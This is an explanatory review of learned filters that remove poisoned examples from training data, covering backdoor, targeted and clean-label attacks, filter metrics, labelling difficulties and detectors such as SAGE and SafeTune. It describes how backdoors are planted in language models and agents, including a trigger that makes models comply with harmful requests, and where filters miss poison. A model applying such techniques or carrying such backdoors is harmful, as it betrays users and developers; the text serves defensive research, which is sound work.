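# Classifiers trained to filter poisoned examples out of training data

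## Poisoned training data and the filter that removes it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples in a training dataset, which changes the behaviour of any model later trained on it. One defence is a learned filter, a separate model that scores how likely each example is to be poisoned. The defender removes the high-scoring examples and then trains a model, called the downstream model, on the rest.

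Developers expose themselves to poisoning because they collect so much of their data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary computer security, which uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away, whereas dataset makers often take data from them. Access can also be cheap. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

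Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes three in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family until the malware-scanning service VirusTotal misclassified it. All three systems kept learning from what people sent them. The evidence on filters comes almost entirely from experiments in which researchers planted the poison themselves.

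### An attack on images and an attack on text

In *BadNets*, the standard image example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs on data that included stop signs labeled "speed limit" and bearing a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered signs it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so a customer testing it on ordinary photographs would have noticed nothing wrong. In this scenario the attacker trains the model for the customer, who never handles the poisoned dataset. A filter helps in the other common case, where the attacker can alter only some of the data and the defender trains the model.

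In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text containing a fixed number of poisoned documents. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of about 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words). In fine-tuning experiments, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. If this finding holds, filtering gets harder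 as datasets grow, because the same 250 documents become rarer without becoming less effective.

### Kinds of poison

Both examples are backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the downstream model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker picks one input, such as a particular photograph, and shapes the training data so that the downstream model misclassifies that input unmodified. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by when the attacker has to act. A backdoor requires an intervention during training and another at test time, when somebody must supply the trigger, whereas targeted poisoning requires only the first. However, targeted poisoning affects only the chosen input, while a backdoor lets the attacker control the model's behaviour on every input that contains the trigger.

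Degradation poisoning has a cruder aim, which is to lower the downstream model's general accuracy. An early case that NIST describes involved spam messages padded with words from legitimate email. A spam filter that learned from them began to block legitimate mail. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it, since accuracy visibly falls. Backdoors and targeted poisoning leave general accuracy almost untouched, which is why a defender has reason to look for them in the data. (Usage varies between authors: Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put "targeted" in front of backdoor poisoning and call degradation poisoning "untargeted".)

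Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are correct. In the traffic-sign attack, the poisoned pictures showed stop signs but were labeled "speed limit", an error that a careful inspector could spot. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the content slightly and leaves the label correct, so a picture of a frog still looks like a frog and is still labeled "frog". Han and colleagues cite a study by Yi Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons.

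Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they suit attackers who can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning platform, but antivirus software assigns the label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to text using the same test, which is that a human checking the data must find its label correct. Much of the text that language models learn from has no class label, and the nearest equivalent to a clean-label example there is a question and answer that read like ordinary material.

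### From labelled examples to a downstream model

To build a learned filter, a defender first needs examples labelled as poisoned or clean. She can make poisoned examples by running known attacks, or have someone inspect a sample of the suspect dataset. She then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using either the raw image or text as input or features that another network has computed from it. When she runs the classifier over the whole dataset, it gives every example a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the example is poisoned.

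Once the examples are scored, the defender has to set a threshold for removing them. SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, removes everything that scores 0.5 or more. Another option is to remove a fixed share of the data, starting with the most suspicious example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of this method with a cutoff that flagged 2% of the examples, because about 2% of the mixture was poison. Outside the laboratory, a defender would have to guess that figure, and would be certain to leave some poison in if the guess were too low or to discard clean data if it were too high.

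After the removal, the defender trains the downstream model on the remaining examples and measures the result. In an experiment, a researcher who planted the poison can count how much of it the filter caught and run the attack against the downstream model. In practice, the defender whom Han and colleagues describe can do neither, because she doesn't know the trigger, the target, the number of poisons or the type of attack. She can measure the model's ordinary accuracy and how much data she has discarded, but for everything else she relies on experiments that she hopes resemble her case.

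### Measuring a filter

Two measures describe the downstream model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases where it does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor in an image classifier, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR as the probability that the model assigns the attacker's label to a test image that carries the trigger. Targeted poisoning has only one test input per attack, so researchers repeat the whole experiment with different targets and count the successes. For a language model, Souly and colleagues use the share of triggered responses that show the planted behaviour, such as a switch from English to German.

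Three further measures describe the filter itself. Recall is the share of all poison that the filter removes, the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes, and precision is the share of removed examples that were poison. An experiment by Han and colleagues shows how far these measures can diverge. They compared SAGE with EPIC on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs, of which 500 were clean-label targeted poison. EPIC uses no labelled poison and drops examples that look isolated during training. The counts below are averages over 20 poisoned datasets, and the three filter rates are calculated by dividing these counts.

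| | SAGE | EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed (of 500) | 480.4 | 59.5 |
| Clean images removed (of 49,500) | 416.5 | 20,114.7 |
| Recall | 96.1% | 11.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 40.6% |
| Precision | 53.6% | 0.3% |
| ASR of the downstream model | 5% | 5% |
| Clean accuracy of the downstream model | 89.9% | 87.9% |

Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 95% of trials. The two methods tie on attack success rate (ASR), although EPIC discarded about two fifths of the dataset and left most of the poison in place. With 20 trials, a single success is 5%, so small differences in ASR mean little. Lost data is unlikely to be the only cause of the drop in accuracy from the undefended model's 94.9%, because Deep k-NN, a third method in the same comparison, removed only about 225 images and its downstream model still fell to 90.1%.

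Papers also use "false positive" to mean different things. Han and colleagues report the percentage of removed examples that were clean, which is 46% for SAGE in this experiment. Those wrongly removed examples make up 0.8% of all clean examples.

A filter's precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. Suppose a filter caught every poisoned token in the 13-billion-parameter experiment of Souly and colleagues and wrongly removed 1% of the clean text. It would discard about 2.6 billion clean tokens along with 420,000 poisoned ones, so roughly one in 6,200 removed tokens would be poisoned. A developer might accept that loss if the discarded text were a random sample, but it would do more harm if the mistakes were concentrated in one language or subject.

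### Defences that work differently

Defenders also look for poison without any labelled examples of it. Outlier detection assumes that poisoned examples differ statistically from the rest. Activation Clustering, for example, splits each class into two groups according to the network's internal activations and flags the smaller group. NIST finds that such methods work better when poison makes up a relatively large part of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested anomaly detectors and an LLM judge (a language model prompted, not trained, to assess each example) on 5,040 benign and 100 poisoned text examples of mathematics training data. The poisoned examples read like ordinary, relevant exercises. Most configurations of the detectors and the judge found none of them, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines precision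 and recall, and 1 is perfect).

Other methods need only trusted clean data. They learn what clean examples look like and treat departures from that as suspect. One such method, De-Pois, assumes by default that a fifth of the training data is verified, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues object that a defender cannot tell from clean examples alone which departures matter, but can with verified poison, because it marks the regions where the attack is at work. This is the main argument for collecting labels of both kinds.

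Some defences inspect inputs after deployment instead of filtering the training data. STRIP, which Wang and Luan describe, perturbs an incoming image and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable, as it tends to when a trigger determines the answer. This approach leaves the backdoor in the model. It is also of little use against targeted poisoning, because the attacker does not change the input at test time.

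Audits examine the finished model. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably causes misclassification. Meta Neural Trojan Detection trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models. This resembles a learned filter, except that each training example is an entire model. NIST notes as a drawback that the defender must first train thousands of models for the classifier to learn from. Audits have a clear advantage over any data filter when an attacker edits a model's weights directly, because, as Abbasi and colleagues stress, such an attack may leave no trace in the training data.

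### Three demands on a filter

Han and colleagues set three requirements: the attack should fail, the downstream model should be about as accurate as if it had been trained on clean data, and the defender should lose few examples. These requirements conflict. Deleting nearly all the data stops the attack but ruins the model, while deleting nothing leaves the backdoor in place. Lowering the filter's threshold makes it delete more examples.

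In the same experiments, neither FLARE nor SAGE both stopped a backdoor attack called Wicked-Blended and preserved the downstream model's clean accuracy. Without filtering, the attack succeeded on 94% of triggered images. FLARE, a clustering defence that works without labels, cut that to 10% but lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 46%. SAGE preserved clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on 46% of triggered images.

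A classifier that separates poison from clean data more sharply could ease the conflict, because the defender would give up less at any threshold. But NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A defender who trains on labelled poison assumes that the poison still hidden in the dataset resembles the poison already found or simulated.

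Attackers have good reason to break that resemblance. Han and colleagues acknowledge that more varied poison would challenge the central premise of their method, and they have not tested their method against it. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker must commit first and she can examine the dataset afterwards with whatever tools exist by then. How much this helps depends on whether a classifier trained on earlier poison recognises later poison.

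## What the label "poisoned" means and where labelled examples come from

Someone has to label examples as poisoned before a classifier can learn to detect them. The usual definition of a poisoned example, one that an attacker inserted or altered to change how a model behaves, combines a motive, an act and a result. In a laboratory all three are present, because the researcher playing the attacker runs the attack and checks that it worked. Elsewhere an example may have only one or two of them, so a defender who collects labels has to know which she is recording.

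### Intent, procedure and effect

Under a definition based on intent, an example is poisoned if somebody made it to do harm. Intent matters when the aim is to hold somebody responsible. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) want very few false positives from the tracing system in *Poison Forensics* because a mistake could lead to a false accusation. But a filter has no access to intent, so it gives identical files the same score regardless of who made them or why.

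One definition is procedural: an example is poisoned if somebody altered it in a known way, for instance by adding a trigger. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition. It starts from a clean dataset, lets an adversary manipulate a certain number of examples, and calls exactly those examples poison. Researchers who plant poison can report recall only because they keep a list of the examples they changed.

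An effect-based definition counts an example as poisoned if it harms a given training run. Shan and colleagues apply a version of this definition to groups of examples. They make the model forget a group, and they treat the group as clean if the model still makes the attacker's error with at least as much confidence as before. They work with groups because one example usually contributes too little to measure. When they tried influence functions, a standard way to estimate the contribution of single examples, precision and recall stayed below 69% on a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, the computation had not finished after 15 days.

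An honest labelling error can be poison under one definition and not under another. An annotator who tags a cat as a dog means no harm and runs no attack, but the resulting example can be identical to one produced by label flipping, an attack that gives examples wrong labels. If poison is defined by effect, the error may or may not count. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave random wrong labels to 20% of the examples in several datasets. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 71.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 97.6% to 95.3% on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. A developer would probably want the mislabelled cat removed, but removing it would count as a false positive in an experiment that defines poison by procedure.

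Suppose an artist alters her pictures before posting them so that a model trained on them learns her style badly. She would say she is protecting her work, while the model's developer might call it sabotage. The pictures are poisoned by procedure if she used a known poisoning method. Whether they are poisoned by effect depends on the model, and perhaps on how many other artists do the same. Researchers already use poisoning for protection. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists a 2021 paper on poisoning as a way to prevent unauthorised use of proprietary data, and *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024) uses it against attempts to reconstruct training data from a model. A filter trained on the artist's method would remove her pictures, and she might be content with that, since the model would then learn nothing from them.

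An inserted example that does nothing is the hardest case for a definition by effect. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports attempts to plant a backdoor in AI agents that call software tools. The attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned examples, but it succeeded 1.02% of the time with 80 and 97.13% of the time with 100. Judged by effect, the 40 examples were harmless, although the researchers made them in the same way as the 100. An attack's success also depends on the dataset. One clean-label backdoor that Zeng and colleagues tested succeeded 99.98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 6.4% of the time on GTSRB, with 10% of the target class poisoned in both. Han and colleagues tested a targeted attack called Feature Collision with 500 poisoned images per trial, and it failed in 65% to 85% of trials even with no defence in place.

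Even a successful attack can include poisoned examples that contribute little or nothing to it. Shan and colleagues tested this on poisoned photographs that their system had missed in a backdoor attack triggered by a pair of eyeglasses. Removing those photographs before training lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08% on average, while removing an equally large random set of poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

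Defining poison by procedure is the most practical of these options for training a filter. Every example gets a label before any model is trained, and the label doesn't change when the rest of the dataset does. However, recall then counts harmless and dangerous poison equally. Defenders ultimately care about the poison's effect, so researchers also report the downstream model's attack success rate.

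### Labels from forensic work

Han and colleagues expect verified examples to come from data forensics, incident response and inspection. Forensic work begins after a deployed model has done something wrong. In Shan and colleagues' system, the model's owner supplies the misclassified input, and the system sorts the training data into two clusters by how the examples influence the model's parameters. It rules out a cluster if the error does not depend on it, then splits the remaining data again until it can rule out nothing more. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the system identified were poison, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison.

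These labels are accurate, but they cover a single incident. Shan and colleagues deliberately look only for the poison that caused the observed error. If a second attacker had poisoned the same dataset, a defender who labelled everything else clean would mislabel that attacker's examples. She must also be sure that poisoning caused the error, since models make ordinary mistakes too. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) adds that the system performs worse when the training data is unbalanced, as collected data often is. The defender also gets these labels only after an attack has worked at least once.

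Similar tools exist for language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a backdoored answer to the fine-tuning examples behind it with nearly 100% precision. The researchers created the poison by adding the same trigger to 5% of 5,000 examples, so the result may not hold for more varied attacks.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces unsafe suggestions from code-completion models back to training files. When a user reports a suggestion, a language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, and a search retrieves the training files most similar to the reported code. An LLM judge then labels a file as poisoned if it decides that the file contains the same behaviour. Because the label describes the file's content, a file by a careless programmer who made the same security mistake would probably get it too. Gao and colleagues assume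 that users report honestly. An attacker could otherwise file false reports to get innocent code labelled as poisoned.

### Labels from human inspection

The annotator study that Han and colleagues cite comes from Zeng and colleagues, who built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each set with a different attack. Three people from three data-labelling companies inspected each set, and nobody saw more than one set, so there were 48 inspectors in total. They saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

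The inspectors were good at spotting wrong labels. They caught 91.67% of the poison in the label-flipping set and about 89% across ten attacks that changed both the image and the label. They missed over 86% of clean-label poison, where flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The clean-label figure comes from five of the 16 attacks, and so from 15 of the 48 inspectors.

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Some of these may have been ambiguous pictures or honest errors in CIFAR-10, because the question did not distinguish wrong labels from attacks. At the average rates, inspectors checking 1,000 images that included 100 clean-label poisons would flag about 14 poisons and 82 clean images, so only about 15% of the images labelled "poisoned" would be poison. About 9.5% of the images labelled "clean" would still be poison, only slightly less than the 10%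 in the full set. If the poisons had flipped labels instead, that figure would be about 1%.

Zeng and colleagues caution that they used only one dataset, CIFAR-10. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, and people might do better with larger ones. The inspectors also worked by eye, whereas Han and colleagues imagine a forensic expert who scrutinises each example. Such an expert could probably do better, but they assume that her verdicts on clean examples are correct and do not measure how often she errs.

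### Labels from simulated poison

A defender who creates her own poisoned examples knows which ones she altered, so their labels are correct by construction. A program can produce thousands of such examples. However, her poisoned class contains only attacks she knows about and chose to run, and a real attacker may use a different procedure.

Simulated poison may also be ineffective, as the GTSRB result shows. Zeng and colleagues dropped settings in which an attack's success rate was 50% or lower, since there was little to defend against. A defender can apply the same test by training a model on her simulated dataset and running the attack. This requires a training run for each attack, but without it she may train the filter to recognise alterations that a competent attacker would not use.

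A defender who simulates poisoning still needs clean examples. If she draws them from the suspect dataset without checking, she may label somebody else's poison as clean.

### Data presumed clean because of its origin

Many defences trust the source of their clean examples instead of inspecting them. Qi and colleagues assume that the defender has a small clean set, which in their CIFAR-10 tests contained 250 to 2,000 examples. They suggest that the defender could take and label photographs or collect data from trustworthy sources. Outsiders can't tamper with the defender's own photographs, but these may look different from the images in the suspect dataset. A filter trained with them as its clean class could then learn to recognise photographs from the defender's camera rather than unpoisoned images in general.

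Trusting other people's data is riskier. For their clean data, Gao and colleagues took 80,000 Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity on the site. In their threat model, the attacker plants code in public repositories and boosts its visibility through GitHub's metrics. Selecting clean data by stars does little harm in an experiment where the researchers add the poison themselves, but a defender who did the same would be relying on a measure that an attacker can manipulate. A web address can also be an unreliable sign that data is clean, since an expired domain may have a new owner.

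Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on a trusted clean set by putting some poison into that set. The frequency detector, a classifier trained on simulated poison, checks an image's frequency content for traces of triggers. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) is meant to detect backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are meant to remove a backdoor from a finished model, and MW-Net is a method for training a model despite wrong labels. MNTD is measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than chance.

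| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Result with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poison detected (higher is better) | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUC (higher is better) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | ASR (lower is better) | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | ASR (lower is better) | 12.58% | 81.82% |
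| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Clean accuracy (higher is better) | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The evidence supports the claim that some defences fail when about 1% of their trusted data is poisoned, while others tolerate more. With one poisoned image in its trusted set of 100, the frequency detector caught far less of the poison than the 50% that random flagging would catch. MNTD also failed at 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. MW-Net still beat the 70.0% accuracy of an undefended model when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. Zeng and colleagues, and later Han and colleagues, summarise the results more broadly, as a collapse with less than 1% of poison in the trusted set, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%.

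People are best at spotting flipped labels, but even the 1% of poison that would remain after they had inspected for them would be too much for some of these defences.

Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic alternative, Meta-Sift, which extracts a clean set from the suspect dataset itself. It searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, because a model trained on clean data should predict poison badly. On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images with no poison among them under all 12 attacks tested. With 100 trusted images drawn at random from a dataset with 5% poison, the frequency detector caught between 0.2% and 53% of the poison, depending on the attack. With images selected by Meta-Sift, it caught between 88.5% and 100%.

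The method assumes that clean examples outnumber poison in every class, and it stopped producing a set free of poison when Zeng and colleagues poisoned half the data. It also selects only about 5% of a dataset as clean. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the selected images are more consistent than average. If so, a filter trained only on them might mistake an unusual clean image for poison.

### What wrong labels do to a filter

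A filter trained on poison labelled clean learns to pass similar poison. SAGE, which scores each example by its similarity to verified ones, would give lower scores to poison resembling a mislabelled reference. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk but have not tested it. By default, they use two clean references from each CIFAR-10 class. In their targeted attacks, the 500 poisons make up a tenth of one class. If inspection were no better than chance, at least one of that class's two clean references would be poison about 19% of the time.

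When clean examples are labelled "poisoned", the filter learns to remove other clean examples that resemble them. This does more harm when the mislabelled examples have something in common. If inspectors tend to flag blurred pictures, the filter will remove them throughout the dataset, and the downstream model will be worse at recognising them. Large numbers of these mistakes also make the filter miss poison, because when only 15% of the examples labelled "poisoned" are poison, the classifier mostly learns to detect what inspectors find odd.

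For a filter, labelling poison as clean is usually a worse error than labelling clean data as poison. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor in their experiments with a few hundred poisoned documents, and a filter that misses one poisoned example will probably miss others made by the same method. A developer, by contrast, can often do without some clean data. A defender who is unsure how to label an example can leave it out of the filter's training set, which only makes the set smaller.

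## Classifiers trained on simulated poison

A defender can simulate poison by altering copies of trusted examples, then train an ordinary two-class classifier to tell the altered copies from the originals. The classifier learns whatever separates these two groups, which may not be what distinguishes real poison from clean data.

### What the training objective rewards

Suppose the defender has n examples. She labels an example x with y = 1 if she altered it and y = 0 if she left it clean, and the classifier f gives it a score f(x) between 0 and 1. The usual training objective is binary cross-entropy:

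L(f) = −(1/n) Σ [ y log f(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x)) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each example. An altered example contributes −log f(x), which is about 0.01 if its score is 0.99 and 4.6 if its score is 0.01. A clean example contributes −log(1 − f(x)), so an equally confident mistake adds the same amount to the loss for either kind of example. Training adjusts the classifier to minimize the average loss.

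With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the best possible score has a simple form. If half of the training examples are altered, it is

f*(x) = p_sim(x) / (p_sim(x) + p_clean(x))

Here p_sim(x) is the probability that the defender's simulation produces x, and p_clean(x) is the probability that x appears in her clean data. The formula has no term for the probability that the real attacker produces x. A score of 0.9 means that x is nine times as likely under the simulation as under the clean data, for whatever reason.

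A classifier may separate simulated poison from clean data by an accidental difference between them. Suppose the defender saves her altered images as JPEG files but keeps the originals uncompressed. A classifier that detects JPEG compression would separate the two classes almost perfectly, even on examples she had set aside for testing, because they differ in the same way. On the suspect dataset, it would then remove compressed photographs and leave the poison in. Similarly, if one language model wrote all the poisoned text examples and people wrote the clean ones, the classifier may learn to recognise the model's prose.

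The formula does not help with examples that neither the simulation nor the clean data would produce, though a new attack may well produce them. The training loss does not constrain the scores of these examples, which depend on the classifier's design and on chance.

Training on equal halves also makes the scores misleading as probabilities. Suppose 1% of the suspect dataset is poison and the simulation imitates that poison perfectly. An example that scores 0.5 then has a 1% chance of being poison, and one that scores 0.99 has a 50% chance. A defender who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 would delete data on weak evidence.

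### Imitating the traces of triggers

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built an early filter of this kind for backdoored images. They had noticed that triggers which are hard to see in a picture can be obvious in its frequency spectrum. To compute the spectrum, they used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a weighted sum of wave patterns that range from gradual changes in brightness to fine ripples. If a picture has N₁ by N₂ pixels and g(x, y) is the brightness at each one, the weight of the pattern with frequencies k₁ and k₂ is

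D(k₁, k₂) = w(k₁) w(k₂) Σ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k₁/N₁] cos[π(y + ½)k₂/N₂]

where the sum runs over all pixels and the factors w only set the scale. A large weight at a high frequency means that brightness changes abruptly within a few pixels. This is uncommon in natural photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and the weights fall off roughly with the square of the frequency.

Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers and found strong high-frequency components in all of them. The cause depends on how the attacker adds the trigger. A small patch, such as a white square, has sharp edges, and representing a sharp edge takes many high-frequency components. Because the DCT is linear, these add to the photograph's own spectrum. A watermark across the whole picture is largely unrelated to the pixels beneath it, so brightness jumps where the two meet. Blending in a faint copy of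 an unrelated photograph has a similar effect. Some nearly invisible triggers are themselves fine-grained noise. One attack used a generative network to change people's facial features, and such networks build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a smaller one, which leaves high-frequency traces.

The researchers did not train their detector on any of these triggers. They made the poison class by altering clean images in five ways:

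- adding a white rectangle of random size in a random place
- adding a rectangle of random colour
- adding random noise
- drawing shadows of random shape
- blending in a faint copy of another image from the dataset

They then applied the DCT to every clean and altered image and trained a classifier on the results. For CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the classifier was a six-layer convolutional network trained on 100,000 examples, half of them altered. For PubFig, a set of face photographs, they used images 224 pixels wide, and a linear model was enough. Larger images have more high-frequency weights, so there are more places where a trigger can appear.

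The detector caught an average of 98.5% of the poisoned images across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. On CIFAR-10, its recall ranged from 90.5% for a white square to 100% for a trigger that changes only a few pixels. Its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was about 2.3%, which can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall because half of each test set was clean.

A comparison classifier trained on the raw pixels did far worse. It flagged 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 images with the white square and 1.9% of clean images, although its training data contained thousands of white rectangles. The labels were the same for both classifiers, and the DCT is reversible, so it added no information. It made the property that the rectangles share with real triggers easier to learn. For a defender who simulates poison, the choice of representation can therefore matter as much as what they simulate.

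Zeng and colleagues describe the detector as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. This is true in the narrow sense that no tested trigger appeared in the training data, but they had just analysed the attacks and picked the five alterations because these follow the same general methods. A random white rectangle is close to the white-square trigger, and a faint copy of another image is close to the blending attack. The generated facial features are better evidence of generalisation, because they resemble none of the five alterations. The detector caught all of these images, although the accuracy in that test implies that it also flagged about 12% of the clean faces, compared with 1.4% in the other PubFig tests.

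The researchers also used the tested attacks to choose the network. They tried eight designs on CIFAR-10 and chose the six-layer one because only it caught more than 90% of the poison from each of the six attacks in that comparison. The other designs often did just as well in training. One three-layer network classified 97.2% of its training examples correctly but caught only 14.6% of the images with the few-pixel trigger. A wider three-layer network scored 98.4% in training and caught 97.8% of those images, while a five-layer network scored 98.6% and caught 82.6%.

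A defender with only simulated poison could not tell from the training scores how much recall varied. The few-pixel trigger seems to have been a case where the training loss did not determine how well a detector would do, and small differences between networks decided the outcome. The published recall comes from a detector chosen with knowledge of the test, so one chosen without it could have done much worse.

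### Moving the detector to other datasets

A defender may want to train a filter once on a public dataset and use it on others. Zeng and colleagues tested this with two sets of traffic-sign photographs, the German GTSRB and the Chinese TSRD. In some tests, they first tuned the detector on 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered ones. The table gives the range of recall across triggers, and the last column is again calculated from accuracy and recall.

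| Detector trained on | Tested on | Poison caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6–100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.2–100% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned on GTSRB | GTSRB | 45.7–100% | 17% (9% in one test) |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 86.4–100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned on TSRD | TSRD | 84.0–99.9% | 25% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 86.8–100% | 71% |
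| GTSRB, tuned on TSRD | TSRD | 87.1–100% | 33% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traces are universal across datasets, so a defender can train on public data and still detect attacks effectively. The recall figures support this conclusion, but the false positive rate undermines it. The detector trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly flags 63% of clean images in GTSRB, so it would discard about 22,000 of the 35,288 clean signs in the training data. A detector that flags most images would catch most of the poisoned ones even if it could not distinguish them from clean ones.

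The researchers attributed the loss of accuracy to the difference between the datasets. The simulated poison still resembled the triggers, but the clean images had changed. The detector had learned how much fine detail is normal in CIFAR-10, and photographs of signs may contain more because of their hard borders and lettering. That would also explain why even the detector trained on GTSRB flagged 12% of clean signs.

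Tuning helped considerably, but it reduced the CIFAR-10 detector's recall for the blending attack on GTSRB from 96% to 46%. On TSRD, recall for the same attack was 92% after tuning. A defender also may not be able to find 100 clean images in an unfamiliar dataset, and in the Meta-Sift experiments a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones was enough to ruin this type of detector.

For the triggers discussed so far, Zeng and colleagues measured only detection and did not train a downstream model on the filtered data. They trained one only for triggers designed to leave no frequency trace, after tuning the detector on such a trigger. In those tests, rejecting triggered inputs after deployment accounted for nearly all of the fall in attack success. Their main results show that a classifier could recognise the common image triggers of 2021, but not how many poisoned images it could miss before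 a model trained on the remaining data learned the backdoor.

### Multiplying a few known attacks

The researchers could imitate poisoned images with rectangles and noise because they had found a trace that very different triggers share. Where no such trace is known, a defender can collect examples of real attacks and produce variations on them. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor et al., 2026) does this for hardware-design code.

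Engineers fine-tune language models to write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a chip's circuits by specifying how signals move and change between its storage elements. Each training example pairs a request in English with the code that fulfils it. In a poisoned pair, the request contains a trigger and the code contains a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that stays dormant until a rare condition activates it. A model fine-tuned on such pairs can acquire a backdoor. The usual benchmarks for these models check whether a circuit works, and a circuit with a dormant Trojan still does.

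SafeTune screens the code by its structure. A parser converts each design into a data-flow graph, in which the nodes are signals and operations and the connections show which of them depend on which. Renaming a signal or rewriting a comment leaves the structure of the graph unchanged, whereas an added circuit brings new nodes and connections. A graph neural network then reads the graph. It represents every node by a list of numbers and updates each list using those of the node's neighbours. SafeTune's network has two such layers, so a node's final numbers reflect the part of the circuit within two connections of it. From all the nodes together, the network computes a probability that the design contains a Trojan:

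p = softmax(GNN(G)), and SafeTune removes the pair if p ≥ τ

Softmax turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, and G is the graph. Rezakhani and colleagues do not give the value of the threshold τ. They also do not report recall or a false positive rate, so readers cannot tell how much poison the filter removed or how much sound code it removed as well.

A companion model handles the English requests. It converts each request into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and a set of 100 small decision trees uses them to predict a risk score between 0 and 1. The trees learn by minimising the squared difference between their prediction and a label. A formula computes the labels from signs such as Trojan-related words, suspicious numeric conditions and phrases that sound like triggers, so the labels do not record whether a request was poisoned. At best, the model learns to apply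 the formula's scoring to requests that use different words, and a trigger made of innocuous words could get a low score. This part of SafeTune generates several paraphrases of each request and keeps the one with the lowest score, rather than removing any requests.

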